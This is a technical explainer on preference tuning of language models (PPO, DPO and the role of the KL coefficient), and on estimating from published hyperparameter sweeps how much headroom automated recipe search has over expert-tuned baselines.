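# How much automated tuning can gain in preference training: estimating the ceiling from hyperparameter sensitivity

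## What preference tuning is and what the estimate is for

Preference tuning is the stage of language-model training in which a model learns from judgments of which of two answers is better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, has trained on a set of example answers. It makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that people, or another model used in their place, prefer. Developers use it to make chat models more helpful and to get them to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Most of the literature calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some of the methods involve no reinforcement learning and much of the feedback now comes from other models.

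The outcome depends on many choices: which comparisons to train on, which method to use, how fast and how long to train, and how far to let the model drift from where it started. A complete set of these choices is a *recipe*. People tune recipes by changing something, training, scoring the result and then changing something else, and that loop looks like an obvious candidate for automation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) already went further in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They let automated researchers propose both the training methods and the data for reducing failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with results scored on public safety benchmarks.

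The estimate is meant to show how much automation could gain over a recipe that skilled people have already tuned. Running the search would measure this directly, but it can take a great many training runs. A quicker way is to look at published sweeps, in which researchers train the same model repeatedly under different settings and report each score. If the scores barely change, the argument goes, a search could not improve the recipe much. Published sweeps would then put a rough ceiling on the gain before anyone runs the search.

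### From example answers to a tuned policy

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers to make those answers more probable. The result is called the *SFT model*. The rest of the process uses comparisons between answers. For each prompt $x$, the developers collect two answers, often by sampling both from the SFT model, and a person or a strong language model marks one as the winner, $y_w$, and the other as the loser, $y_l$.

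Learning from such pairs takes some assumption about how a preference arises. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

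If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%.

From here there are two routes. On the older one, developers first train a *reward model* $r_\phi$, a network with weights $\phi$ that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer. Its loss is

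$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of labeled pairs. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser, so minimizing it pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Only differences enter. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, which will matter in a moment.

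The developers then train the language model itself to earn high scores. The objective, which they try to make as large as possible, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the *policy*, the language model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first term is the average reward, over all the prompts, for answers the policy writes (the subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the answer $y$ comes from the policy). The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers to which the reference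 model gives little probability. The *KL coefficient* $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is useful because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it trained on, and because a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the standard reinforcement-learning method for maximizing this objective. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores the whole answer, and that score is added at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each token's share of the penalty, $\beta(\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is subtracted at that token. Another network, the value model,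 predicts the reward to expect from each unfinished answer. The update then raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than about 20% in one round. The policy then writes new answers and the loop repeats.

DPO (direct preference optimization) does without both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution on paper:

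$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the results sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless in practice, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

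and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

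This is the reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward. People call that quantity the *implicit reward*. An answer has a high implicit reward if the policy gives it a much higher probability than the reference model does.

### What the settings do

The learning rate is the size of the step that training takes after each batch. A rate that is too low leaves the policy close to the SFT model, while one that is too high makes training overshoot or become unstable. Batch size is the number of examples that go into one step. A larger batch makes the direction of each step less noisy but allows fewer steps per pass over the data. In PPO, a large batch also makes the answers stale, because the policy that wrote them has changed slightly by the time it learns from the last of them. An epoch is one pass over the data, so the number of epochs is how many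 times the policy trains on each pair (in DPO) or each prompt (in PPO).

Preference data define what "better" means. Ivison and colleagues compared fourteen datasets, whose labels came from sources including web-forum votes, human raters and GPT-4. The policy learns whatever the labelers favored, which can include longer responses.

In PPO, those preferences reach the policy only through the reward model. The reward model approximates human judgment, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce answers that it scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, named this overoptimization. As the policy moves away from its starting point, true quality rises at first and later falls. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the early gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence,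 and the turning point depends on how many comparisons were used to train the reward model. The best $\beta$ therefore depends on the reward model. A better reward model allows a lower $\beta$, and Ivison and colleagues lowered it when they moved to a larger reward model.

Their pilot experiments, for a 13-billion-parameter open model called Tülu 2, also give a fair idea of what tuning by hand looks like:

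| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Values of β tried | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | 0.05, 0.0325, 0.025, 0.01 |
| β kept | 0.01 | 0.05, or 0.0325 with the larger reward model |
| Learning rate kept | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Epochs kept | 3 | 1 |

For DPO, the neighboring values of $\beta$ are a factor of ten apart, as are the three learning rates they tried. This coarse search may still have found a recipe close to the best available one, but we can't tell from the table.

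### Why β means something different in DPO

In PPO the coefficient $\beta$ multiplies an explicit penalty, and lowering it lets the policy move much further from the reference model. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers, and one has a reward higher by 1. Under the exact solution above, the ideal policy favors the better answer by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, at $\beta = 1$, and by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, at $\beta = 0.1$.

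In the DPO loss, $\beta$ scales the implicit reward inside the sigmoid rather than multiplying a separate penalty term. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) describe it as a temperature in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, and they warn that some codebases use the name "beta" for a weight on part of the loss. Even so, $\beta$ is usually interpreted as it is in PPO. Lambert teaches in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, that a small one lets it over-optimize, and that the final distance is "static" because the dataset and $\beta$ determine it.

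That is correct about the optimum. A real run takes a finite number of steps, and there the reading can break down. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out how. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between winner and loser, compared with the reference model. The loss on one pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and its slope is

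$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

At the start $\Delta = 0$ and the slope is $-\beta/2$. Under plain gradient descent, a tenfold cut in $\beta$ therefore shrinks the first step tenfold, as if someone had turned down the learning rate. Suppose further that training in effect stops once the slope falls below some tolerance $\tau$. The final gap is then

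$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big) \quad\text{for } \beta > 2\tau,$$

and for any smaller $\beta$ the policy never leaves its starting point. Above that threshold the distance climbs to a peak near $\beta = 4.6\,\tau$ and then declines. Kruzhilov fitted a $\tau$ of about $6\times10^{-4}$ for one small model, which puts the end of the dead zone at $\beta \approx 0.0012$ and the peak near 0.0028.

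It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary recipes, because those runs used plain gradient descent. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, rescales its steps and hides much of the effect except at very small $\beta$. The usual reading probably holds as a rule of thumb at common settings, but a sweep that includes very small values may be measuring a learning-rate effect instead. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes larger values of $\beta$ as giving stronger updates and smaller values as anchoring the model more tightly to the reference model, the reverse of what Lambert teaches. Both accounts are partly right, because a larger $\beta$ makes the first update larger but also puts the optimum closer to the reference model.

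Training length matters too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO and two related losses at seven values of $\beta$. The final KL divergence clearly depended on $\beta$, but KL also kept growing within a single epoch, and under looser constraints quality peaked after about a quarter of the data. How far a DPO policy moves from its reference model therefore depends jointly on $\beta$, learning rate and number of steps, and a sweep over $\beta$ with the other two fixed tests only some of the possible combinations.

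The DPO loss is not a reliable way to compare recipes. Kruzhilov shows pairs of runs with nearly identical validation losses in which one policy had moved several times further than the other. An automated search that ranked recipes by loss would rate those policies as nearly equal, so it has to score their answers instead.

### How researchers score the answers

Helpfulness scores mostly come from a judge, a strong language model that sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The policy's *win rate* is the share of prompts on which it beats a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard both work this way, and AlpacaEval 2 has a length-controlled version because judges tend to favor long answers. Instruction-following tests such as IFEval don't need a judge because a program can check their instructions, such as a word limit.

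Safety is measured with two kinds of tests. Tests of harmful compliance measure how often a model carries out harmful requests, and ToxiGen does something similar for toxic text. Tests of over-refusal, such as XSTest, measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. Both are necessary because a model that refused everything would appear perfectly harmless but be useless.

### Kinds of automated search

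Grid search tries every combination from a fixed list. Gorbatovski and colleagues swept at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method, and trying every pair would take at least 24 runs per method. Random search draws combinations at random from set ranges. According to *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), it is a surprisingly strong baseline when the number of settings is moderate. Bayesian optimization fits a quick-to-evaluate statistical model, called the surrogate, to the scores so far, then picks the next combination where the surrogate's prediction is good or very uncertain.

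Language-model agents replace the surrogate with a language model. In LLMTuna, a tool that accompanies *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the model receives past configurations and their scores, along with context such as the training code, and proposes the next configuration. Other agents can rewrite the training code itself. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares these agents with ones that only choose values within a fixed search space, a difference that matters for the argument below.

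### The argument for a low ceiling

Call the set of recipes that a search may try the *recipe space*. The argument then runs:

1. Across the recipe space, outcomes differ by a measurable amount.
2. Skilled people already work near the top of that range.
3. A search can gain at most what is left between their recipe and the best one in the space.
4. So automating the tuning can speed up the work only to a limited degree.

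Published sweeps and ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) measure how much outcomes differ between recipes. The effects of numeric settings, preference data and reward models need to be assessed separately. Safety also needs its own assessment, because a recipe can improve helpfulness while making safety worse. The estimate then has to exclude differences due to chance. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds get different scores, so the best score in a large sweep tends to overstate how good that recipe is.

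Whether skilled people already tune close to the ceiling depends on the baseline from which the estimate starts. The best recipe can be much better than an untuned default but barely better than a well-tuned recipe, and authors often report the larger gain. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026), a study on tabular data, recommends starting a classical search from a good default rather than paying for a language model in the loop. If that also holds for preference tuning, a fair part of the apparent skill of an automated search comes from a good starting point, which people who tune recipes already have.

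The limit on what a search can gain holds by definition as long as the recipe space is fixed. It no longer holds once an agent may write a new loss function or build a new dataset, as Chen and colleagues' agents could. A sweep over $\beta$ gives no information about recipes it didn't include. The test here is to compare the estimated ceiling with automated searches that people have run.

Turning a limit on score gains into a limit on speedup requires converting scores into time. The *speedup* is the time people need to reach a given quality, divided by the time they need with automated search. One extra point on a benchmark may take an afternoon of work or several months, depending on how fast people were improving when they reached that score. Also, no sweep can rule out a large speedup by showing a ceiling on quality, because a search that never finds a better recipe than the experts' could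 still find an equally good one in a tenth of the time.

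## Choosing the baseline and the gap to measure

Researchers who run a sweep end up with a list of scores, and there are three different subtractions that can pass for "the gain from tuning". Let $\Lambda$ be the recipe space, $\lambda$ one recipe in it, and $s(\lambda)$ the score that recipe gets on average over random seeds. Write $s^*$ for the highest value of $s$ anywhere in $\Lambda$, and $S$ for the recipes that a sweep actually tried. Then

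$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{spread} &= \max_{\lambda\in S} s(\lambda) - \min_{\lambda\in S} s(\lambda),\\
\text{default gap} &= s^* - s(\lambda_{\text{default}}),\\
\text{remaining headroom} &= s^* - s(\lambda_{\text{expert}}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{default}}$ is a standard recipe not adapted to the task, and $\lambda_{\text{expert}}$ is the recipe that skilled people chose after tuning. Remaining headroom is the only one of these measures that bounds how much a search can add to the experts' work. The default gap also includes the gain the experts have already made, $s(\lambda_{\text{expert}}) - s(\lambda_{\text{default}})$, and the spread depends on how bad the worst recipe tried was.

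Suppose the worst recipe in a sweep scores 30, the default 44, the experts' recipe 51 and the best recipe in the space 52. The spread is then 22 points, the default gap 8 and the remaining headroom 1. A paper could correctly report that tuning matters a great deal in this case, even though an automated search would improve on the experts' recipe by at most 1 point.

Real sweeps look like this too. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, studied LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the model's own weights frozen. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on math problems at twelve learning rates and three batch sizes, with three runs for each combination. These are the average accuracies, in percent, around the peak:

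| Batch size | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.43 | 20.00 | 19.93 | 17.99 | 11.71 | 1.52 |
| 64 | 15.65 | 17.54 | 19.73 | 20.46 | 19.83 | 13.33 |
| 128 | 13.68 | 15.92 | 18.58 | 19.60 | 20.32 | 16.95 |

Scores in the full sweep range from 0.00 to 20.46. Someone already using batch size 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ could gain at most 0.46 points by switching to another setting in the sweep, which is less than the standard deviation of the best setting across its three runs (0.79). Including very high learning rates also inflates the spread. At batch size 16 it is 18.9 points, but leaving out the four highest rates, where training mostly fails, cuts it to 10.2 without changing the best score.

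If the experts' recipe lies in the search space, headroom can't exceed the difference between the best and worst recipes there, so a small spread over the whole space would imply small gains. A small spread over the few recipes in a sweep is much weaker evidence of small gains, and a large spread doesn't show how much headroom there is.

### The default gap shrinks when the default improves

Researchers in automated machine learning call the default gap tunability. In *Tunability*, Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018) define it as an algorithm's error on a dataset with a reference configuration minus its error with the best configuration for that dataset. They estimated it for six standard algorithms on 38 classification datasets, using about 500,000 training runs for most of the algorithms. They report it in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5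 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Their results depend heavily on the baseline. For gradient boosting, the average gap was 0.043 when they measured it from the software package's default settings. It fell to 0.014 when they instead used the single configuration that did best on average across all the datasets, and to 0.017 when they chose that configuration on some datasets and measured the gap on others. For elastic-net regression the gap fell from 0.069 to 0.024 (0.037 on held-out datasets), while for support vector machines it fell only from 0.056 to 0.042. Changing the default did not change the best achievable score, so about two thirds of the apparent gain from tuning gradient boosting came from a poor default.

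Even the improved default uses the same settings for every dataset, so an expert who has tuned on the task at hand will usually start closer to the best achievable performance. In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020) measured tuning risk, the performance lost by leaving a setting at its default, across 59 datasets. For some settings, the default was no worse than tuning, and in some cases it beat a search with a limited number of trials.

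### Gains that came from a weak baseline

The same confusion has produced large claims in language-model research. AdamW is the standard optimizer for pretraining, and a series of papers reported that replacements for it were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care, on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Speedup here is the number of training tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss divided by the number the other optimizer used, so it measures savings in training data rather than in researchers' time.

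Wen and colleagues found that no alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a tuned AdamW, and that the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Much of the remaining speedup claimed in earlier papers came from the baseline. Many of those papers had used AdamW with the learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, and tuning that learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast for a model of 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues also point out that the Soap paper used a separate sweep for its baseline, and that its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what they measured.

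Tuning the learning rate for each method also shrank the gains reported for variants of LoRA. Lee and colleagues audited 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate. Some of those papers had claimed gains of tens of percent. When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for nine variants and plain LoRA on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of the ten methods finished 0.84 percentage points apart. In their other comparisons, which included four of the variants, the differences were mostly below 2 points. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) swept learning rates on a set of language-understanding tasks and found only one variant whose peak performance clearly exceeded plain LoRA's.

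These results suggest that a well-tuned ordinary method is hard to beat. They also show that researchers often don't tune their baselines, so a published recipe can't stand in for $\lambda_{\text{expert}}$ just because skilled people wrote it.

### How much a sweep can miss

The best recipe in a sweep belongs to the recipe space, so its true score is a lower limit on the maximum, $s^*$. (Its observed score may be too high by luck, which the section on chance covers.) Estimating headroom requires an upper limit, and that requires assumptions about the recipes nobody tried.

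The usual assumption is that scores fall away smoothly from the optimum. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the score falls by 8 points when the learning rate is ten times too high or ten times too low, and that it falls with the square of the distance on a log scale:

$$s = s^* - 8u^2,$$

where $u$ is the distance from the best rate in powers of ten. On a grid with steps of ten, the best rate can lie at most halfway between two neighbors, at $u = 0.5$, so the sweep misses at most $8 \times 0.25 = 2$ points. With steps of two, the halfway point is at $u = \tfrac12\log_{10}2 \approx 0.15$ and the sweep misses at most about 0.2. If the best rate is equally likely to be anywhere between grid points, the average misses are a third of those.

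In general, a setting that costs $c$ points at a factor of ten from its optimum, swept in steps of $h$ powers of ten, leaves at most $ch^2/4$ unfound. If the settings don't interact, these amounts add up:

$$s^* \;\le\; \max_{\lambda\in S}s(\lambda) + \sum_i \frac{c_i h_i^2}{4}.$$

With five settings as sensitive as the one above, a grid search in tenfold steps could miss a total of 10 points, compared with only about 0.9 for one in twofold steps. This is one reason the tenfold steps in Ivison and colleagues' DPO search matter.

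We can test this with the LoRA sweep, because its twelve learning rates contain four grids whose values are spaced by a factor of ten. At batch size 16, the best scores on these grids are 20.00, 19.93, 18.43 and 17.99. A researcher using one of them would therefore have missed up to 2 points, depending on where the grid began. A parabola fitted to the four highest scores peaks at about 20.2, which suggests that the full grid, spaced by a factor of about 1.8, missed about 0.2 points.

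Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, give better grounds for assuming a parabola. They trained 1,024 random configurations for each of three tasks: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a language classifier and training an image classifier. Near the optimum, a quadratic surface plus normally distributed noise fitted the scores closely, and that region held 34% to 57% of the configurations. The fit is encouraging for numeric hyperparameters like the learning rate, but none of the tasks was preference tuning, so someone would need to repeat the experiment with DPO or PPO before relying on the result there.

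Scores stop varying smoothly with the hyperparameters where training becomes unstable. In Lee and colleagues' sweep, one LoRA variant at batch size 128 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻³ averaged 12.86 with a standard deviation of 10.03 over three runs, so some runs had evidently worked and others had collapsed. A parabola can't describe a region like that. If the best recipe is close to one, as recipes with high learning rates sometimes are, neighboring scores are of little use for estimating the peak.

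Besides smoothness, the formula requires the optimum to lie inside the range swept, because if the score is still rising at the last value tested, its maximum is unknown. The settings also have to be numeric, because there is no halfway point between two preference datasets, and results from five datasets don't limit how well a sixth could do. Finally, the set of possible recipes has to be fixed in advance, so the formula doesn't apply to agents that write their own loss functions.

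### When two settings interact

Adding up the separate effects from an ablation can badly mispredict the result of changing several settings at once, as the table above shows. At batch size 16 and a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the score is 20.00. Raising only the batch size to 128 lowers the score by 4.08 points, and raising only the rate to 1.1 × 10⁻³ lowers it by 8.29. The sum of the two effects predicts a score of 7.63 for making both changes, but the actual score is 20.32.

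The reason is that the best learning rate rises with the batch size, so the good recipes lie along a diagonal ridge. A one-at-a-time sweep from that starting point would find each setting already at its best value and stop. Here it costs almost nothing, because the ridge is nearly level. But suppose it slopes upward. Let $x$ and $y$ be the distances of two settings from the experts' values, in powers of ten, and let the score (invented once more) be

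$$s = 50 - 8(x-y)^2 - 2(x+y-2)^2.$$

The experts' recipe, at $x=y=0$, scores 42. Increasing either setting alone tenfold lowers the score to 40, and decreasing it tenfold lowers the score to 24. An ablation that changes one setting at a time by factors of ten would therefore make the recipe look optimal. But increasing both settings tenfold raises the score to 50, so the recipe has 8 points of headroom that such an ablation cannot reveal.

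A finer grid helps somewhat. Changing $x$ alone gains up to 1.6 points, with the best value about 2.5 times the experts'. If the experts keep that change and then tune $y$, the score reaches 47.7, and further passes bring it close to 50. Wen and colleagues tuned their optimizers this way, sweeping one setting at a time and repeating the passes until no change improved the loss by more than 0.003. This finds the best value for each setting with the others held fixed. The resulting combination is usually good but not guaranteed to be the best.

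Strong interactions may be fairly rare. Probst and colleagues measured the joint gain of a pair of settings, meaning what tuning both together adds over tuning only the better one. For decision trees, the largest joint gain was 0.0055, from two closely related settings (the smallest group the tree may split and the smallest group it may leave at the end of a branch). The next largest was 0.0019. Adding up the gains from tuning each setting separately can also overstate the ceiling. For gradient boosting, these gains add up to 0.026, nearly twice the 0.014 available from tuning everything, because several settings fix the same problem.

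Preference tuning probably has at least one ridge, because $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of steps jointly affect how far a DPO policy moves.

### Scores as a function of trials

A gap also depends on how many recipes somebody has tried. According to Probst and colleagues, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) observed that some settings of a neural network matter on every dataset and others only on some, which explains why random search tends to beat grid search. If only one of two settings matters, a five-by-five grid tries only five values of it in 25 runs, whereas random search tries 25. The number of settings that matter near the optimum is the effective dimension, $d$.

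Lourie and colleagues turn this into a formula. On a quadratic surface, the recipes within $g$ points of the best form an ellipsoid whose width in each direction grows with $\sqrt g$, so its volume grows with $g^{d/2}$. For a random recipe near the top, then,

$$P\big(s(\lambda)\ge s^*-g\big) = \Big(\frac{g}{G}\Big)^{d/2},$$

where $G$ sets the scale. The chance that all of $k$ trials miss this region is one minus that probability, raised to the power $k$. Setting it to one half gives the typical (median) shortfall after $k$ trials, ignoring noise:

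$$g_k = G\,\big(1-2^{-1/k}\big)^{2/d}.$$

With an invented $G$ of 20 points, the shortfalls are:

| Random trials | Two settings matter | Five settings matter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.1 |

Halving the shortfall takes about twice as many trials when two settings matter, and almost six times as many when five do. A large automated search can therefore gain more when many settings matter at once. Lourie and colleagues estimate $d$ and $s^*$ by fitting this kind of curve, with noise included, to the scores from a random search, which also gives confidence intervals for the best possible score. This is probably the most direct way to estimate an upper limit from a sweep. In their tests, 48 trials were enough to project how the search would continue if the search range contained the optimum. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) uses the same four-parameter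 description, which includes a separate term for seed noise.

Papers rarely report enough random trials for such a fit. They can still report the best score to expect from $k$ trials, a practice that Lourie and colleagues trace to Dodge and colleagues (2019). Given $n$ scores sorted from worst to best, $s_{(1)},\dots,s_{(n)}$, the expected best of $k$ random draws is

$$E_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{(i)}\left[\Big(\frac{i}{n}\Big)^k - \Big(\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^k\right].$$

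The bracketed term is the probability that the best draw is the $i$-th score. For the twelve LoRA learning rates at batch size 16, one draw averages 11.8, the best of five averages 18.7 and the best of ten averages 19.6. A search that finds the recipe scoring 20.00 therefore gains 8.2 points over a single random guess, but only 1.3 over a person who tried five random rates. This comparison favors automation, because people who know the method don't choose learning rates at random.

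### Checking a paper for a tuned baseline

A paper's account of its tuning is usually enough to judge whether its baseline can serve as $\lambda_{\text{expert}}$. The relevant details are how many runs each method got, which ranges the researchers searched, whether the best values fell inside those ranges or at the edge, and whether the new method had a larger budget than the old one. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists the hyperparameters a strong AdamW baseline should tune, including the learning rate, warmup, decay schedule, weight decay, gradient clipping and batch size.

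Two preference-tuning papers with careful hyperparameter searches show how these checks work. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) object to the common practice of comparing the best version of a new method with an old one at fixed default settings. They tuned DPO and two related methods on a 14-billion-parameter model and widened the search ranges until scores leveled off or became erratic, so the study does well on the range check. The search budgets were less even, because for each learning rate and number of epochs they tried 5 values of $\beta$ for DPO but 24 combinations of settings for SimPO, a variant with no reference model and one more setting to tune.

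Equal numbers of runs might not be fairer, since 24 runs would cover one setting far more finely than two. Plotting $E_k$ for both methods avoids the choice by comparing them at the same number of trials. In their experiments, the methods had similar best scores, but DPO's scores fell sharply between its best run and its 75th percentile. The plot would also have shown this drop, which can't be seen from best scores alone.

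*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) runs DPO twice from the same SFT model, using the policy from the first run as the reference model for the second. For ordinary DPO, Pan and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$ from 0.005 to 1.0 at one learning rate, then four more learning rates for each of the two best values. This came to about 15 runs per model, more than many papers give a baseline. Pre-DPO's second run had its own hyperparameter search in addition to the one that produced its reference model, so the new method got roughly twice as many tries. Pan and colleagues found that training DPO for twice as long doesn't close the gap, so extra training doesn't explain it, but extra tuning still could.

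Many of the chosen settings also lie at the edge of the search range. In 9 of the 16 final recipes, counting all methods, the learning rate is 1 × 10⁻⁶, the highest value tried. For both models that started from a base version, DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.005, the lowest value tried, and for one of them the learning rate was also at its limit. Ordinary DPO might have scored higher outside the range, so those two comparisons don't reliably measure the gain over a tuned baseline. For the two models that started from an instruction-tuned version, DPO's best values fell inside the range. Pre-DPO raised their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.3% to 39.3% and from 52.2% to 53.3%, and these are better figures for estimating headroom.

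## Measuring the effect of learning rate, KL coefficient and loss function

Gorbatovski and colleagues measured several of these gaps in one sweep. They compared eight loss functions that, like DPO, train directly on preference pairs. They trained Llama (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 14 billion) on math problems. They also trained the smaller Llama to summarize Reddit posts. For most loss functions, they tried the full grid of six or more values of $\beta$ and four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶.

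Each run took three to six hours on eight GPUs, or one to two GPU-days. A grid of 24 recipes for one loss function on one model therefore took 24 to 48 GPU-days, and the whole project used about 651. Few teams tune a baseline this thoroughly, so the project's best recipes are reasonable stand-ins for $\lambda_{\text{expert}}$.

### The choice of loss function

Four of the eight loss functions (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are *pairwise*, meaning they depend only on the difference between the winner's score and the loser's. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are *pointwise*, meaning they push the winner's score up and the loser's score down separately. The results below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The SFT model scored 10.27.

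| Loss function | Type | Best recipe | Average of the next two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.25 | 24.38 | 3.87 |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.18 | 26.52 | 1.66 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.65 | 26.66 | 0.99 |
| DPO | pairwise | 26.82 | 25.83 | 0.99 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.21 | 22.16 | 1.05 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.19 | 22.53 | 0.66 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.15 | 22.21 | 0.94 |
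| ASFT | pointwise | 20.82 | 19.98 | 0.84 |

(Gorbatovski and colleagues report the best score and the mean of the top three, and the last two columns follow from those.)

The peak scores of the eight loss functions span 7.4 points, but those of the four pairwise losses span only 1.4. On average, the pairwise losses beat the pointwise ones by 5.13 points. To test this difference, Gorbatovski and colleagues split the eight scores into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. No other split gave the first group as large an advantage, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The test treats each loss function as one observation, so it doesn't measure how much scores vary between repeated training runs.

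They explain the gap by what happens to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Suppose the winner has a score of 3 and the loser a score of 1. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference of 2, and its gradient is already small (0.12 for the logistic loss with $\beta=1$). ASFT's gradient is $\sigma(3)-1=-0.05$ on the winner and $\sigma(1)=0.73$ on the loser, so training still pushes the loser's score down strongly. Lowering both scores by 2 would make the two gradients equal in size without changing the ranking. On this account, a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to move the average score for each prompt, which leaves less for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

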